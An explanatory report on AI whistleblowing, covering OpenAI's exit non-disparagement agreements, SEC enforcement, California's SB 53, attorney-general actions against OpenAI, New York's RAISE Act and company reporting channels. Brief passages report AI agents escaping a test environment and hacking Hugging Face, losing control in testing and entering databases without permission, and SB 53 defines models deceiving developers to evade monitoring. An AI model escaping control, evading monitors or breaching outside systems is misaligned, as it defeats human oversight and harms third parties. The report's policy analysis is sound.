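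- **No criticism.** The employee promised not to make disparaging statements to "any third party" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- **No mention of the agreement.** The employee had to keep its terms secret "now and forever".
- **No interference.** The employee could not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers or investors. The post's authors took this to forbid almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, thought it only stopped people from stealing those relationships.
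- **Open-ended liability.** Anyone who broke these promises would owe "all damages OpenAI might incur".

In return, employees kept what they already owned.

Departing employees did not always get 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One person asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Most people signed. When one former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would not be able to sell it. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can usually sell only at occasional "tender offers" that it arranges. Someone excluded from those would own equity worth millions on paper and have no way to turn it into cash.

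### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its AI grew more powerful. He refused to sign the exit papers, although he believed this would forfeit equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes him in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) as the first person to refuse. Kokotajlo still had to keep the confidentiality promises he made when he joined, but he could say that the exit agreement existed.

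On 17 May Vox reported the terms. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Documents that Vox published on 22 May made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the founding papers with the equity conditions in April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that spelled out the 60-day rule. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The clause decided whether people kept much of their pay, so it seems harder to overlook than most, though executives do sign papers they have barely read.

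OpenAI then said it would never take away vested equity, would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and would release former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause the company also promises not to criticise the employee, and some senior people had probably negotiated one. Asked about tender offers, a spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change.

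Former staff could not easily tell how well OpenAI's assurances protected them. Some received emails releasing them from the clause, while others were told that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker promise. One recipient pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Another wanted to announce the release but noticed that the secrecy term still applied, and asked OpenAI for permission to disclose that the clause had existed.

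The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, but at first identified only five who had publicly confirmed their release. It raised the suspicion that OpenAI had left some people out. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper replied that she was "quite confident" the company had released nearly everyone. Her sources included about half a dozen people she had spoken to before and after the release. She was probably right, but confirming this took a reporter with private sources.

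### The rule against impeding reports

In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 to protect its whistleblower programme. The rule, which eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* reproduces, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The only exception protects communications between lawyers and clients.

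The SEC first used the rule against a contract in 2015. KBR, an engineering firm, had required employees to get its lawyers' permission before discussing certain internal investigations with outsiders. KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. It also had to try to contact staff who had signed the agreement and tell them that they did not need permission to talk to the government.

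The SEC later applied the rule to subtler wording. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm had asked clients who received settlements to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. It agreed to pay $18 million (SEC, *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 2024). The SEC (2023) had already applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, so being privately held did not exempt OpenAI.

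The SEC can find a violation without showing that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting, as it did in May 2026 in a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. About 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC acknowledged that it knew of nobody the clause had kept from reporting and of no attempt to enforce it, but found a violation because the clause removed a reason to report. Foot Locker paid $148,000, although it had begun dropping the clause before the SEC contacted it.

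That comes to $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, the penalty for 500 OpenAI agreements would be $500,000, and OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Vox published its reports. The J.P. Morgan penalty was far larger, but a company that expected to pay the Foot Locker rate could treat the penalty as a cheap way to buy silence.

### The July 2024 complaint

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements with the SEC. On 1 July 2024 their lawyers followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The lawyers were Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm from the KBR case, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. They alleged that OpenAI had:

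1. used non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
2. required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities
3. made staff keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements were evidence of a violation
4. made staff give up whistleblower rewards

The lawyers asked the commissioners to approve an investigation immediately, to check whether OpenAI's reforms complied with the rule, and to make sure that the company fixed all the old agreements. They argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI had already changed its documents, as the SEC had done with KBR, so that other AI companies would take notice.

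The second and fourth allegations closely match KBR and Foot Locker. The first is more debatable, because OpenAI could argue that a confidential tip to a regulator isn't "calculated to harm" anyone's reputation. But an employee who had to decide within a week might not have risked millions on that reading.

The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive agreements for over a decade. His office passed it to the press, and The Washington Post first reported on it on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. His staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and set a deadline of 15 August for answers. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal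 authorities and what OpenAI had told them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. Any request for permission would suggest that staff believed they needed it. His party was then in the Senate minority, and his deadline had no legal force. In 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. Foot Locker's was the first settlement under the rule since January 2025, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, and no settlement with OpenAI has come to light since. The SEC may have investigated the complaint and dropped it, may still be investigating, or may never have started, and as with any tip, it doesn't have to say which. The whistleblowers had used a lawful channel to complain that OpenAI was obstructing it, but the visible results came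 from reporters and a senator.

### Silence without enforcement

OpenAI says it never took anyone's equity, but the clause could deter criticism without being used. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would take it if she published a critical blog post. Publishing would cost her $100,000 on average, which is more than most people would pay to publish a blog post. She might have put the chance near zero if she had known that OpenAI had never punished anyone, but the secrecy term stopped former colleagues from telling her.

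She could have asked a lawyer, but seven days is a short time to find one, and lawyers disagreed about the agreement. A commenter in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum thread, called it "completely unenforceable" because a contract normally can't impose surprise terms without giving something new in return, but admitted to not having seen the papers or researched California law. A lawyer who drafts such agreements told Mowshowitz that non-disparagement clauses were a normal condition of equity and that anyone who signed without legal advice had themselves to blame, but the lawyer also thought a seven-day deadline was seriously wrong.

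The fear also persisted after OpenAI dropped the clause. William Saunders, a safety researcher, signed the exit agreement when he left in February 2024. OpenAI told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he told TIME that June that he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars".

Not everybody felt this pressure. One former employee, who went on to work at the evaluator METR, wrote under the LessWrong post that the prospect of losing money had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought people were held back more by ordinary confidentiality and by the fear that a company would stop cooperating with them or make life harder for their friends inside it. The agreements were one reason for silence among several, and nobody has shown how many reports they prevented.

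The agreements also made former employees' silence impossible to interpret. According to the LessWrong post, at least a dozen former OpenAI staff were working on AI policy, and several more on safety evaluations. If one of them never criticised OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether they thought well of the company or had promised not to criticise it. The post therefore asked everyone free of the agreement to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative.

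### What companies may still require

American law limits these contracts through separate rules for different kinds of disclosure. Rule 21F-17 and the trade secret immunity each cover one kind. Federal labour law protects most employees below management when they discuss working conditions. California voids exit terms that stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has also barred the largest AI developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

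An AI company can still require its staff to keep model designs, test results and internal discussions from the press. Outside the protected subjects, it can also generally pay a departing employee not to criticise it in public, provided the contract allows the reports that the law protects. OpenAI gave up its standard non-disparagement clause voluntarily. Another company could still adopt one with a paragraph of exceptions at the end, and a worried employee might not trust those exceptions.

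### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of years of expensive work, and possibly a dangerous system with its safeguards removed.

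Secrecy can also help safety work. In June 2024, AI company staff published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam called the letter "a massive crack" in the trust that safety teams need, because other people in the company had to know that the safety team would keep their confidences. He had a point, since engineers will admit less if they expect their admissions to appear in a newspaper.

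None of this justifies a non-disparagement clause, though. An engineer who reveals how a model works already breaks a confidentiality agreement, and one who steals the weights commits a crime. The non-disparagement clause adds something only when someone criticises the company without revealing secrets, for example by arguing that a safety policy on its own website is inadequate. Forbidding such criticism doesn't protect the weights or confidential information, and if the criticism is false and damaging, the company can sue for defamation.

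A better defence is that some departures involve real disputes, which both sides may want to end without a public quarrel. A mutual clause that an employee negotiates with a lawyer, for new money, seems fair to both sides, although it should worry anyone who later hires that person to evaluate the company. OpenAI's standard papers offered no new money and bound only the employee. The company also hid the agreements' existence, which it would hardly need to do if it wanted an honest settlement.

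Confidentiality agreements are harder to judge than non-disparagement clauses, and they probably suppress more speech. Kokotajlo believed he was giving up a fortune to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, yet he still could not freely disclose what he had seen there. He and Saunders told TIME that broad confidentiality terms made it risky to speak about dangers even without a non-disparagement clause. Removing those terms altogether would help people who steal trade secrets as well as whistleblowers. Extending the trade secret immunity to disclosures about dangers that break no law would be a narrower change, but it would also have to block lawsuits for breach of contract.

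## California's SB 53 and the state attorneys general

When staff left OpenAI in 2024, no California statute protected employees who warned about a dangerous but lawful AI model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act protects some employees who report such dangers and forbids contracts that would stop them. It also requires the largest AI companies to send monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern internally. How much it helps a particular worker depends on a few definitions.

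### Who may report, and what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the enacted text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI was large. The number of frontier developers has almost certainly grown since then. No frontier developer may retaliate against the employees the law covers, but only large ones need an internal reporting process.

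A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower chapter recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
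- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

It isn't clear how many people count as covered employees, and the courts may have to decide. LawAI points out that a broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent theft of the weights. A narrow reading includes only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks.

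A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

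These conditions leave out some very bad outcomes. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage they do. The definition also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, information that people can already find elsewhere, and any "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful federal activity has killed people before, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

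The act's duties to publish safety reports apply to models above the computing threshold, but under the whistleblower chapter an employee can report a danger from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including a smaller one.

The employee can take the report to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether the statute means the state or the federal Attorney General, but another part of the act requires the Attorney General to report to California's legislature, so it almost certainly means the state's. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists are not on the list, even if the danger is imminent.

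The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation, so someone who is honestly mistaken but had good grounds is still protected.

### What the company owes the employee

A large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send the reporter a monthly update on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

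An employee who reports a concern hears from the company more often under SB 53 than under the European directive. But SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the investigation or require the company to give reasons for its conclusion. A company could write "we are still looking into this" every month for a year. If it writes nothing, the employee gains no new right to speak publicly, though they can go to the Attorney General, as they could from the first day.

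LawAI also worries about who runs the process, since the statute does not define "reasonable". A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, and nothing expressly forbids it from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. That will often be easy if few people may use the process. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal process, but needs "reasonable cause", a stricter standard, for protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the process correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fires them.

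Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. It can display a notice in the workplace and send the equivalent to new and remote staff, or it can write to each covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgement. The yearly letter would help employees more, because it gives them good evidence that the company considers them covered.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show, on the balance of probabilities, that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstating the employee, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The court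 can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

This right to sue matters because the employee controls it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act gives private individuals no way to enforce its other duties. Luskin complains that the chapter does not spell out back pay or damages, though it keeps every remedy available under other state laws. The official fine for retaliation is trivial. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The same company could owe up to $1 million for breaking its published safety framework.

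### Three people who know about the same danger

Suppose Mara, the tester in the invented example, works for a large frontier developer that plans to release a model on 1 April. On 2 March she finds that the model, after some coaxing, gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, including steps she can't find in any published source. The company's safety framework is so vague that releasing the model would not violate it.

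Mara's job is to assess this sort of risk, so she is almost certainly a covered employee, and her test results give her reasonable cause for concern. The company would struggle to dismiss her report as "duty speech", a routine part of her job, because the chapter mainly protects people whose job is to deal with risk.

Mara reports through the internal process that day. Her first update is due at the start of April, at about the time of the release, and the directors might not see her report until the end of May. SB 53 doesn't require the company to delay the release. She can also go to the Attorney General on 2 March with full protection, but LawAI doubts that he has a clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. If the company fires her on 20 April, she is in a strong position to sue.

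Lena, a product engineer, builds the app that customers will use to access the model, and she reads Mara's results in a shared document. Her job doesn't include assessing or managing such risks, so if she warns the Attorney General, SB 53's protection for reports of danger doesn't cover her. She has to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects every employee, but only for reports of lawbreaking.

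SB 53 did make that older section more useful to her. A large frontier developer must now comply with its own published framework, so breaking a safety promise in it violates state law, and any employee can report the violation. A false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. If the framework had promised never to release a model like this one without better safeguards, Lena's report would be protected. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework is vague, her best option is probably an ordinary lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. Luskin thinks California's courts already give AI employees significant rights when a dismissal violates public policy.

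Owen, who tests the model alongside Mara, is a contractor. Neither section covers him, though he may have seen everything she saw and may even have run the test himself. LawAI and Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, both think a lawyer could argue that some contractors are really employees, most plausibly those who work full-time for one company. If Owen doesn't count as an employee, the company can end his contract the day after he reports. He could report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but in most cases an incident counts only if somebody has already been harmed.

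### How the protection shrank

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to replace SB 1047, his stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom. The experts Newsom then asked for advice also recommended protecting contractors, and the early drafts of SB 53 did so.

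The draft changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists the concessions made "to address opposition concerns". They included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, counting some types of critical safety incident only if they cause actual harm, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Public Press reports that the same amendments limited protection to staff with safety duties.

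Nobody has said publicly who asked for the whistleblower changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and a spokesperson later wrote that his office was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing to the newsroom. He said AI companies feared that insiders would reveal proprietary information, and that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. This is a much better argument against protecting leaks to the press than for excluding contractors, because SB 53 protects only reports to officials, such as the Attorney General, and to people inside the company, and exempts covered employees' reports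 from the state's public records law.

A better defence, from LawAI, is that the people responsible for these risks are the most likely to judge them correctly. But this is a reason to expect better reports from Mara than from Lena, and the "reasonable cause" test already screens out people who don't know what they are talking about.

The Public Press is right about who lost protection, but wrong that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after somebody has died or been injured. The requirement of actual harm appears in the definition of critical safety incidents, which helps determine who is a covered employee. A covered employee may report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk, so Mara does not have to wait for a disaster. When a reporter asked Wiener whether the law covered concerns raised before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after", and the text of the law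 supports him.

The threshold is still not easy to meet. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the difficulty, since the employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof. But employees would still have to estimate whether a new kind of accident could kill 51 people before risking their careers, and company lawyers would later challenge the estimate. Federal laws on aviation, railways and cars set no such number, and the Public Press found that they also cover contractors. Workers in other safety-critical industries have had protection for reporting lawful dangers for years, though Wiener called it "a very bold new step".

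Ganz and Koch are friendlier to the law than the other critics. They welcome the new rights, but object that SB 53 leaves it to employees to report specific dangers that companies can keep to themselves. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but doesn't have to tell the state about a particular new danger until it becomes an incident. They also note that the late changes removed protection for outside evaluators, who have less to lose than employees, so a nondisclosure agreement can silence them.

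Ganz and Koch think good implementation could make up for much of this if the state hires people who understand AI. In a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, so the figure deserves some caution.

### The first year

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The most detailed study so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published that November with Scott Singer as lead writer. The title describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks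 their claims.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step". They write that risks which were hypothetical when it passed have become documented, such as models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In their view, California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and has to strengthen independent evaluation. It must also prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state is still deciding some basic matters, including which companies the rules should cover and how much detail a safety framework needs. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the state office that receives incident reports.)

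It will be harder to find out how many employees have used the whistleblower provisions. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, anonymised and combined, of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. If only a few people have come forward, he may be able to say very little without identifying them.

Newsom has proposed reversing part of the 2025 compromise. On 18 November 2026 he published recommendations from a new expert panel, which included protecting contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. These changes would help Owen, but they would help Lena only if the legislature also widened the definition of a covered employee.

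### California's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI

A state attorney general can demand documents and sue a company, which an employee cannot do just by filing a report. On 29 September 2026 Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. His office was already investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to contact the office.

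Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to properly monitor tests of models it knew to be dangerous. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

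The dispute over the subpoenas shows that the Attorney General can order a company to hand over its records, but if the company hands over too little, his office needs a judge to compel it to produce more. The office also needs to know what is missing, and an insider can help by telling it which test reports exist and who wrote them.

Bonta sued under the state's older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not SB 53. He is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. SB 53's penalties are up to 400 times higher, but the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more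 than 80 times during testing, and it probably did not have to report most of these cases under SB 53.

The lawsuit could still help employees whom SB 53 leaves out. If testing a dangerous model without proper safeguards is an unlawful business practice, as the state argues, then an engineer like Lena who reports such testing is reporting a violation of law, and section 1102.5 protects her. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the testing is unlawful, and she could point out that the state's chief law enforcement officer takes the same view. A ruling against Bonta would weaken that argument considerably.

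### New York's portal and the RAISE Act

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked for tips more directly, urging workers who knew of dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). Employees and others can use her office's secure whistleblower portal and may remain anonymous (Fingerlakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

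She made the appeal more than three months before New York's main AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Covered developers must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November James set up a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

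Until January, she has to rely on data security and computer hacking laws and on her general civil powers, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The firm also warns that the alert may oblige companies to preserve documents if they reasonably expect an investigation. That could help someone like Mara a good deal, because her logs would otherwise be deleted on their normal schedule.

Much of the RAISE Act's wording comes from SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reports that industry lobbied heavily to align the two, and that a draft amendment from Governor Kathy Hochul copied the California law almost word for word. The sponsors kept some stronger provisions, and New York relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI workers. That law covers anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no minimum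 of 50 victims, and LawAI notes that it includes contractors. If Lena and Owen worked in New York, both would probably have protection they lack in California.

Neither attorney general has to answer a tipster. Covered employees in California can use the state's whistleblower hotline, and the law that set it up requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate authority for "review and possible investigation". His office must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, which LawAI overlooks when it says the external channels have no confidentiality requirement. But the office doesn't have to tell the caller what happened, and no deadline applies. SB 53 also lets it pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government without telling the person who made them. In New York, James offered confidentiality but set no date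 for a reply.

Prosecutors have the same good reason as the SEC to keep an investigation quiet. They could still acknowledge each report within a week, as the European directive requires of national authorities, without revealing their plans. California requires a company to write every month to an employee who reports it, but doesn't require the attorney general, who could sue the company, to reply.

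## Internal channels at AI companies and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous way to report dangers, but each company designs its own channel. Outsiders can judge a channel only if the company publishes its rules, and few companies do. OpenAI has published more than any other developer. Its channels can also be tested against a real case, because two of its employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

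### Who has published a policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the press exposed its exit agreements, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, had been running its Publish Your Policies campaign, which had more than 35 signatories, since July 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), four of the six major developers (Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral) had still released nothing or only fragments of their policies.

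In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since all such policies apply mainly to a company's own people. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta did not respond to questions for Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

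AIWI argues that companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. This is a guess, and AIWI has a stake in showing that publication matters, since it is an advocacy group that has discussed OpenAI's policy with the company's leaders. US law already requires the audit committees of listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, so these companies have some way to handle reports. *AI labs’ internal channels*, AIWI's review of what seven developers have disclosed, found wide variation in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviewers, but it can't settle how the undisclosed systems work.

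### OpenAI's two procedures

The three-page policy that OpenAI (2024) published first let employees take a concern to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. A safety concern counted as misconduct only if somebody had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. Someone who thought a launch was premature had to tell the team responsible for it. The policy set no deadlines, provided for feedback case by case, and asked employees not to investigate for themselves. Transformer criticised the legal team's role, which creates the conflict of interest that LawAI worries about under SB 53.

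OpenAI (2026) replaced this in January 2026 with a much longer policy that puts the Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line. It also creates a separate category for AI safety concerns, with its own procedure:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, and workplace dangers | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
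| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security team or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No date |
| Fact-finding | An investigation, if the allegation is credible | A review by Compliance and subject experts |
| Result | An update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances | Notice that the review has ended, with no date |

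OpenAI's safety category covers much more than SB 53 does. An employee doesn't need to show that anyone has broken a rule or that more than 50 people might die. Contractors can use it too, though OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI staff. Mara, the tester in the invented example, could report her missing monitoring records without making a legal argument, because OpenAI lists "weaknesses in data governance, monitoring, or rollout safety protocols" among its examples.

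OpenAI promises less to an employee who raises a safety concern than to one who reports misconduct such as a false expense claim. Compliance reviews a safety concern to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If it concludes that they are, it can close the matter. It can also take the concern to senior leaders, an internal group of safety leaders, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new deadlines but doesn't mention that OpenAI lists them only in the procedure for misconduct.

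OpenAI has a decent argument for treating misconduct reports and safety disagreements differently. A misconduct investigation can usually establish who did what. But two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe, and a formal investigation might only make everyone defensive. This doesn't explain the lack of a timetable, because the NRC's panels handle the same kind of technical disagreement, and they have a timetable and must give reasons.

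AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, at least in part. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives, and it found no way for an employee to appeal a bad outcome or take it directly to the board. The policy also did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, although the company may provide them in practice.

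OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith. According to AIWI, employees usually can't enforce a promise like this in court, because most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time. Employees also take a risk if they try to keep proof, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking its documents outside its own systems "unless protected by law", and the law on taking documents is unsettled. OpenAI also lists leaking to the press as misconduct.

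Anonymity depends partly on trust. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line. But in February 2026, according to cases AIWI compiled from press reports and other public sources, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaked information with staff messages and documents to find out who had seen that information. Looking for the source of a leak is different from identifying someone who used the company's own hotline, but employees who are nervous about being identified may not care about that difference.

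### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025. If Mara worked at Anthropic, she could use the channel for scaling policy breaches only if leaving the model unmonitored broke that policy. If the company had never promised to monitor such a model, she would need another route, which she couldn't have compared with other companies' before taking the job.

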